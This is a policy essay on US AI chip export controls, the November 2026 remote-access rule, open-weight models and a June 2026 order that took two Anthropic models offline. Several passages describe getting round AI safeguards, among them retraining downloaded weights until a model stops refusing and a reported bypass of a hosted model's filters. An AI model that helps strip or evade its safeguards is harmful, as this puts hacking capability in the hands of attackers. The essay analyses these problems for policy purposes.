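A proposal known as conditional export controls would extend earned trust to the hardware. BIS would let a buyer have more chips if an independent laboratory had tested and certified the chips' security features. These might include the timed location check described earlier and firmware that stops working if somebody tampers with it. For instance, BIS might let a little-known operator in Thailand buy 500 ordinary chips a year or 5,000 certified ones. If some of the certified chips stopped responding to location checks, the operator would have to show an inspector where they were before it could order more.

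Trusted access would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build good security features, because those features would let them sell more chips. If a law simply required the features, manufacturers would have a reason to do only the minimum.

However, if somebody found a way round a certified feature after the sale, the operator in Thailand would already have its 5,000 chips. It would be sensible to start with modest increases and allow larger ones as the features survived attempts to break them. The operator would still need vetting, because location checks do not identify tenants.

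### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies are better placed than chip manufacturers to know who rents a chip. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with hacking. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag for companies that rent out computing power, but BIS never enforced the rule.

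Such checks resemble those a bank makes before opening an account. A cloud company would ask for registration papers, trace the owners, find out what the customer wanted the computing power for, and check again if the customer's use suddenly grew. Applying the scheme only to large customers would keep it fairly cheap, and a student renting one chip for an afternoon cannot train a dangerous model. But a front company can produce registration papers, so cloud companies could refuse to rent large clusters to any customer whose owners they could not identify, although they would lose some honest customers who valued their privacy.

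The Trump administration has tried to increase sales to friendly countries. In July 2025 an executive order told the Commerce Department to promote packages of American AI technology abroad, from chips to applications. That October the department asked for views on the resulting American AI Exports Program, mainly from potential exporters, as Omaar (2025) noted in a response for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The program addresses one half of the case for trusted buyers, which is selling to allies, but it still needs some way to ensure that those buyers do not rent the chips to China.

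### The rule of November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence when all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody exports, re-exports or transfers an AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
2. They know, or are aware of a high probability, that it is going to a data centre outside the United States that meets the next two conditions.
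3. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.
4. The access is "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

A company that fits the last description, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, is a restricted-country company even if it operates somewhere else. China is the embargoed country that matters most for this trade. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 embargoed countries, while National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22.

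According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies the rule to a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a company from a restricted country or provides models to one. A Singaporean firm could therefore bring a data centre in Johor under the rule by selling a Chinese bank access to a model hosted there. In such cases, the chip control also restricts who may use a model.

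A separate requirement covers buyers in five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), who need a licence whatever they plan to do with the chips. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt only if the exporter files monthly reports on the quantity and performance of the chips and the parties to the sale. Holland & Knight also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but BIS leaves this out of its summary of the rule.

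WilmerHale points out that the exemption for American companies does not apply to section 744.24. Suppose a data centre wants to buy 5,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on where the data centre is and who owns it.

| Data centre | Licence because of location | Licence because of the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Malaysian owner | Yes | Yes |
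| Malaysia, US owner | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| France, French owner | No | Yes |
| Virginia, US owner | No | No |

The last row concerns chips that stay in the United States. These have not been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from an American site. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in Virginia without the licence required in Johor. American officials can at least inspect a site in Virginia and serve its owner with a court order, but without something like the 2024 proposal, they may not know who is renting the computing power.

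### What a seller has to find out

The KYC records that a chip exporter must now get from a data centre must show whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

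The presumption gives exporters a reason to ask awkward questions that they might otherwise avoid so they could claim ignorance. But it rewards good paperwork, and a dishonest operator may keep better paperwork than an honest but careless one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to demand this information from their customers. Katten recommends new contracts that ban resale and allow audits, which would help if the audits are carried out.

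The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence even if it took no part in importing them. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this in advance, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

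Data centres that were already renting this much to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", a phrase that leaves BIS free to choose the penalty. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule also contradicts itself on shopping and social-media recommendation systems. Its text exempts them if the exporter files a report, but its introduction indicates that their operators will need a licence after 90 days, as Katten observes.

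BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. It generally presumes denial when a restricted-country company wants to buy the chips, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of approval if it asks to rent them instead. This makes some sense, because an operator can disconnect a tenant but cannot recover a chip that has been shipped to China. The rule's strictness will depend mostly on which applications BIS approves.

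BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. An honest operator could then lose its supply because of its neighbours' evasion or its government's neglect.

The rule also limits who can have chips made. A Chinese company could otherwise design its own AI chip and pay a factory outside China to produce it. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. BIS set this restriction mainly because of China, but it also affects designers in Israel, a close American partner. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" category and will face disruption unless they already have BIS's individual approval.

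When BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, it kept the general validated end user programme and the rule that extends US controls to foreign-made AI chips (National Law Review, 2026). But an operator in Malaysia that invests in excellent security can no longer earn the special status for data centres. It has to apply for licences, while an American company next door is exempt because its headquarters are in the US. The November rule takes account of whom an operator serves, but it rewards good behaviour less than the Diffusion Rule did.

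### Whether BIS may regulate computing services

BIS advised in January 2009 that the EAR did not cover rented computing power, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services but has not become law. WilmerHale thinks this support implied that BIS needed new authority, and doubts whether existing law allows every part of the November rule.

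BIS can answer that it is still regulating hardware. The licence requirement applies when someone sends a chip or changes what it is used for, and export controls have long depended on end use. The EAR already define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

That is a good argument for new shipments, because an exporter can refuse to sell until it has an answer about the tenants. It is weaker for chips that an operator bought two years ago, when BIS still said that computing services were outside its rules. The operator could argue that its new tenant receives a service and never becomes the user of an exported item, which is close to what BIS used to say.

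BIS has gone further, claiming that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since November 2023 the EAR have required a licence to send AI chips to most countries "for an entity" with a headquarters or parent in China. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located elsewhere, which would presumably own or operate the chips. BIS now says the phrase always covered chips in other companies' data centres too, if a company from a restricted country bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power, and it tells violators to report themselves.

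Many companies had understood the phrase more narrowly, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". In earlier guidance, issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). But the same guidance (BIS, 2026) said that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips because of this requirement. An operator that relied on this has a reasonable complaint if BIS prosecutes it for arrangements made in 2024.

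The government itself may be divided. BIS (2026) said in its press statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

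### What the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre crosses the 12 million threshold when it rents out 758 of them, or fewer of the newer chips. The figures below show the most chips a site could rent to a restricted-country company without crossing the threshold, using the National Law Review's TPP estimates.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that stay under the threshold |
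|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 |

This is a small installation by current standards. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 95 such servers need about one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is less than half of what a single recipient could have bought each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule, though that allowance applied to delivered chips and the threshold applies to rented computing power.

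At 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s running for a 30-day month could perform:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take these chips about seven years. No developer would wait that long for one model, so the rule covers any rental large enough to train such a model in a reasonable time at one site. The rule offers much less protection against training a model like Kimi K2.5, which is estimated to have taken 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips could do that training in about seven and a half months, and nearly twice as fast if the developer could use 8-bit numbers throughout.

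The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at any moment, not how much it uses in total. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold and could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If it rented 1,500 for a week, it would exceed the threshold but could perform less than a twentieth as many operations. A limit on total operations would correspond more closely to the danger, but it would be harder for exporters to apply because they would have to predict how long each customer would stay.

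It is also unclear whether the operator must add together the use of different customers. Some law firms describe the threshold as an amount provided to "a company", and others as an amount provided to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. The operator would need a licence if it had to add them together, but not if it counted each start-up separately. Adding them together would prevent one company from avoiding the threshold by renting under ten names, but it would also mean that the operator needs a licence to serve ten small, unrelated firms.

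### Splitting the work among sites

BIS anticipated that people might avoid the threshold by renting a little computing power from many places, so it counted "linked data centres" together. These are sites that a network connects so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The connection can be digital as well as physical. An operator therefore cannot split a large cluster across four buildings and count each one separately.

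Training GPT-5 in three months at unlinked sites would take about 21,000 H100s, spread over 28 sites with up to 757 each. Training Kimi K2.5 in the same time would take only three sites. BIS's reading of the 2023 rule makes this kind of training somewhat harder, because a tenant's use of more than half of a data centre's computing power can by itself trigger a licence requirement. Each site would therefore have to be large enough to have other customers for at least half its capacity. Three ordinary cloud companies in three countries could meet that condition without knowing about one another.

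The technical obstacle is more serious, because chips that train one model usually have to exchange results constantly, which is slow between distant sites. Some methods reduce the problem by letting each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, usually with some loss of efficiency. If a Chinese company connected its three rented clusters this way, BIS could argue that the clusters had become linked. But no operator would see more than its own part, so no exporter would have the "knowledge" that the rule requires.

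Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites than training one, because each site can hold its own copy and answer requests independently. A group using a model to look for flaws in foreign networks could rent 700 H100s in each of ten places and lose little by spreading them out. The rule is supposed to limit both training and running models, but it limits training more effectively when a customer is willing to split the work.

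Some honest companies with several sites will also keep computing power for restricted-country customers separate from the rest, as Morrison Foerster advises them to consider. This is a reasonable way to keep clear accounts, but from outside it may look much like evasion.

BIS could narrow the gap by making operators report every large restricted-country tenant to one register, including those below the threshold. Exporters and data centres now hold their KYC records separately, and BIS sees them only when it asks. With a register, an official could notice the same company, or companies with the same owner, at three sites. A register would not catch a tenant that used a different front company at each site, but the tenant would need several convincing fronts instead of one.

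### Megaspeed

The most prominent test of whether anyone can vet a buyer has been Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to add Megaspeed to a list of restricted entities. Both are second-hand accounts of suspicions, and neither reports that a court or BIS found that Megaspeed broke the law.

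At $27,000 each, the price Chinese companies agreed to pay for H200s, 757 chips cost about $20 million. The reported deals are worth nearly 600 times as much, though they probably include servers and more expensive chips. A seller that wrongly trusted a buyer of this size would do far more damage than one that let a small tenant stay under the threshold.

Each possible explanation would require different evidence. If chips left Megaspeed's data centres for China, an inspection or a location check could reveal it. If the chips stayed while Chinese companies rented them, they would pass those tests, and investigators would need customer records instead. Such rentals might have been lawful before November 2026, or illegal since 2023 if BIS is right about tenants that use more than half of a site. Ownership documents could show whether Megaspeed had an ultimate parent in China, in which case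 the exporter would have needed a licence whoever the tenants were. Alternatively, the chips may be where they should be and the tenants may be legitimate.

The November rule leaves the first judgement of the buyer to the exporter, which makes money only if the sale goes ahead. When billions of dollars are at stake, it has a strong reason to accept reassuring answers, and the threat of prosecution may seem remote. For the largest sales, BIS could require an outside auditor to examine the buyer's owners, tenants and sites, and choose the auditor itself so that neither party could pick a lenient one.

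Host governments can independently check some claims made by data centre operators and their suppliers. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. An operator that imported 10,000 H100s and ran them heavily would need well over 10 megawatts. If it drew only two megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to visit. If its electricity use matched its imports, the chips would probably be there and in use, but the inspector would still have to ask who was renting them.

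## The case for open access, and what downloadable models change

Supporters of open access doubt that policing foreign data centres and their tenants is worth the effort. They would let most countries buy American chips and use American models, and rely on domestic rules on how companies test and run their systems.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) makes this case at length. Alvin Graylin studies technology policy at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community. They argue that chip controls pushed China to build cheaper technology of its own and then give it away, and that foreign customers who see Washington switch off an American model will want one it cannot switch off. The most available alternatives are Chinese or open models. They also reject the claim that American laboratories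 cannot slow down because China will not. In China, every AI service for the public has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025.

That record shows that a fast-moving industry can operate under review before release, but not that the review makes models safer. China also uses the review to control content, and a model can pass a check on its political answers without anyone testing whether it can hack into a power grid.

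Stout (2026) reaches a similar position through economics in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. He wants the duty to prevent misuse to fall on whoever can do it most cheaply. For a hosted model, that is usually the provider, since it can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. He also thinks defenders need open models, because a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas a free model running on an organisation's own machines could check logs and flag fraudulent emails. He says that restricting open models while laboratories leave their own services badly guarded would shield them from the consequences of their failures.

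Stout was answering Dean Ball, who wrote the certification plan and now works at OpenAI. Ball had argued that free models discourage investment in better ones. Stout points to Linux, the free operating system on which companies built much of the cloud industry. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because thousands of contributors could share the cost of Linux a little at a time, while a company training a frontier model must spend the money before it knows whether anyone will pay for the result.

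### Whether denial makes rivals self-sufficient

Stout cites a study by four economists that is better evidence than the timing of Chinese releases. They found that a 2007 American export rule aimed at China reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term. The affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. This supports the claim that denying access encourages substitution, but patents don't show that the firms developed working products, and some of the extra research presumably went into replacing what the firms could previously have bought.

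China still looks some way from self-sufficiency in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. In July, the White House alleged that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If that is true, one of China's best open models is better evidence of gaps in the controls than of independence from American technology.

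Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek produced competitive open-weight models anyway. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, would still call them a success if they delayed those models and made them more expensive. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes the middle position that controls can gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. That seems right on the evidence so far, and it leaves room for some chip controls, although Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the controls as a cautionary tale.

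### What the adoption figures count

The figure that open-access advocates quote most often comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage "among the top models" in 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives the same 61 per cent as a share of all the tokens OpenRouter processes. (A token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.)

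If the top models carried 70 per cent of all traffic, a 61 per cent Chinese share of that traffic would be about 43 per cent of the total, plus whatever smaller Chinese models added.

The figure covers only OpenRouter. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud provider, which probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. It also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. The figure also measures the amount of text processed, in tokens, rather than spending or number of customers. A developer who uses a cheap model to sort a million emails and an expensive one to plan a product will generate far more tokens with the cheap one.

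Download counts are an imperfect measure of how much a model is used. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it warns that downloads do not translate directly into products or business use. An automated system may download the same files every night, while a hospital may download them once and use them for years.

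So Chinese models are probably the usual starting point for developers who want to adapt an open model. The figures are much weaker evidence of whether those developers would have paid to use a hosted American model if they had trusted Washington more.

### What followed the June order

On 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promising borderless access. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three announcements were responses to US policy, but they offer no evidence beyond the timing and the slogans.

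Training a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day, so the order cannot have caused Z.ai to build it. The order may have affected the release date, and it very likely affected the advertising. Sakana's slogan suggests that the company expected customers to care about American controls, but it isn't evidence that any of them switched.

The national models are even weaker evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, which both build on Qwen, as examples of countries looking for alternatives. But they wrote less than three weeks after the order, too soon for it to have influenced either project. The teams may have chosen Qwen because it was free, good and easy to adapt. The National Law Review also reports that American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model, so these governments are not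 avoiding American technology as such. Timing also weakens OpenRouter's figures, since most of the growth in Chinese traffic came before June.

A fairer test would compare how foreign and American customers of the same provider changed their spending after 12 June. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, so both groups lost access. If foreign customers then moved away faster, fear of another cutoff would be a plausible reason.

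### Why vetting fails for a downloaded model

A provider can close the account of someone who misuses a hosted model, but a person who downloads the weights has no account to close. They run the model on their own or rented chips, and the developer never sees their requests.

Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. They can leave out the filters that screen requests, and they can retrain the model briefly on examples of forbidden requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training, because the model already has the ability and only needs to change how it responds. If the developer later publishes a safer version, the old copies still work.

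Identity checks on people downloading weights would not solve the problem, because one approved user could pass the files to everyone else. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to impose such checks, and would destroy open access without effectively reducing foreign risks. Tech Policy Press adds that broad controls may move development to countries with looser rules, where American officials would know less about where the models end up.

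### How long a head start lasts

The measured gap between the best closed and open models in 2026 ran from about four months to about eight, depending on the test. If open developers need *L* months to match a restricted model, the time a defender has to look for flaws with it is roughly:

search time = *L* − wait for access − time to fix

The last term is included because finding a flaw protects nobody until the software maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Security researchers commonly give a maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, so three months is a reasonable allowance.

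| When the defender gets access | Search time with a 4-month lag | Search time with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 month | 5 months |
| After 2 months | None | 3 months |
| After 6 months | None | None |

If the lag were four months, the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June, two months after Anthropic's first partners, would have joined too late to find a flaw and expect a fix before attackers had a comparable model. Admitting defenders two months sooner would help them as much as keeping the model exclusive for two months longer, and is probably easier to arrange.

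Repairs have been slower than the table assumes. At the pace of about the first six weeks of the programme, open-source maintainers would take four months to fix 41 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them by the end of that period, and eight months to fix 82 per cent. They might speed up with practice, since many of the reports were recent, but new reports kept arriving. The wider count is much worse, with about 7 per cent fixed after six months.

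In four months, a hospital can also take its patient-record system off the public internet, require a second proof of identity at login, install existing fixes and rehearse working from backups. It cannot rewrite the system in that time. Eight months might be enough to replace an old server that nobody can patch. Most of this work depends more on money and staff than on a restricted model.

thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, explains why even a short lead matters. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. The lead also renews itself, because providers can restrict each new model in turn, and defenders could in theory stay several months ahead for as long as the lag lasts. But any capability that reaches an open model stays available to attackers for good.

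A less careful rival, or a thief who stole the weights, could end the head start sooner than the lag suggests.

### Whether the most dangerous abilities lag longer

The most dangerous abilities may take longer than average to reach open models. Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier on some general tests in July, but it never completed a full attack in the British and American test on Chrome. A government that restricted only those abilities to vetted users might have more than eight months before open models caught up.

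Chinese policy could lengthen the delay. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that often succeeds at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. It would also require a licence to export the core technology of other leading models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

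ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the first threshold, but four above the second, including Kimi K3. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing also promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Whether the proposal slows open releases will depend on how freely officials grant those licences.

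The proposal also weakens one of the arguments for relying on Chinese models. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so now. A company that chose Qwen to avoid an American cutoff would keep the version it had downloaded but could lose access to the next one. It may also come to depend on the services that Chinese companies sell alongside free weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this strategy with Huawei's in telecommunications.

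### Chips and hosts

Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in four bits. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 13 chips, and in practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each. Some large models use only a small part of their network for any one token, which saves computing time, but all the weights still have to be in memory or somewhere the chips can load them from quickly.

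This requirement keeps such a model off most laptops and out of reach of many small criminals, but not out of reach of a state or a gang with enough money to rent two servers. Under BIS's November rule, a Chinese company could rent up to 757 H100s at a foreign site without crossing the threshold, enough to run 47 copies of the model. Chip controls are therefore far better at limiting how many attacks someone can run at once than at preventing the first one. Smaller models will also gain many of these abilities, and some of them will run on a gaming computer.

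Governments can also regulate the companies that host and distribute open models. Many customers would rather pay a cloud company to run a model than buy servers, and Z.ai's models are already available through Amazon's cloud service. A government could require the cloud company to check who uses the most dangerous models, just as it might require Anthropic to check its customers. The government could also ask a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model. Determined users would find another copy, but many careless or inexperienced users would not bother.

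### What export controls can reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The law reaches some of the steps that lead to a dangerous open model much further than others.

| Step | What a government can do | Main limit |
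|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting chips to train | Require an export licence | Smuggling and small rentals |
| Distilling a hosted model | Make the provider detect it, and sanction the company responsible | Fraudulent accounts |
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Require a licence | Theft |
| Publishing the weights | Very little under the EAR | The exemption for published software |
| Running the model as a cloud service | Regulate or sanction the host | Users can run it themselves |

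Export law may not cover hosting, because BIS's power over remote access is in doubt, as Mayer Brown (2026) noted in June. Domestic law could still impose duties on an American host without treating its service as an export.

Even the Diffusion Rule did not control published weights, although WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) observed that whether an open-weight model counted as published depended on its licence terms. The National Law Review explained that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been controlled. This was sensible, since restricting a model achieves little when a stronger one is free to download. But it let any developer, including a Chinese one, loosen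 an American control by publishing a large enough model.

Other laws also have gaps. Putting Moonshot AI on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could export to it, but Stout points out that it would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3. The president can block many foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the act exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks measures against services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court.

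### Whether weights are speech

Congress could require by law a licence to publish the weights of powerful models, but developers would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program he had written or the academic paper describing it. According to Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, a district court held that the paper and the program's source code were speech, and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens.

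Source code is easier to defend as speech than weights are, because programmers write it and read it to understand one another's ideas. Nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers produced by a training process. But researchers publish weights to share their results and let others study them, and a model exists largely to produce language. Another Lawfare article warns that careless AI laws could fail because of America's strong protections for speech.

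In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Courts have already defined such protections for other licences. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly.

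If those rules applied to weights, officials would have perhaps 30 days to examine a model that a university wanted to publish. If they objected, they would have to show a judge evidence that it was dangerous. The university would not have to prove the model harmless, which no test can do. The judge could review classified evidence in private. The weights would have to stay unpublished until the ruling, since a court cannot undo a release, so a long case could use up much of the four to eight months in which the decision still mattered. The licence would also not bind a developer in Beijing.

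## The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two models

A government can act much faster against a hosted model than against published weights. On 12 June 2026, a US Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from two hosted models led Anthropic to switch both off in one evening. The department used export law, which it had applied to AI mainly through chips, to restrict access to models by citizenship.

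### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

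The government knew about the release in advance. US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not bar.

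On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, more than 100 US institutions according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he kept the right to adjust the restrictions. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so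 for the next four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners. Since the licence requirement had gone, that limit depended on the company's agreement with the government. In September, the successor to Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

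### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from Lutnick's last letter. Anthropic had to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

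Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments:

1. Give government testers early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, with company staff to help.
2. Tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
3. Supply computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
4. Work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

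Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases but led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, another part of which had taken the model offline because the old safeguards failed.

The settlement gives Anthropic little protection. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the exact terms are undisclosed, and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. It is unclear whether a late report of a minor jailbreak would count as a breach.

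### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had a commercial reason to want them available.

The fear had some basis. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. A broad enough bypass of those safeguards would have given any subscriber that ability. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" and that officials had first begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

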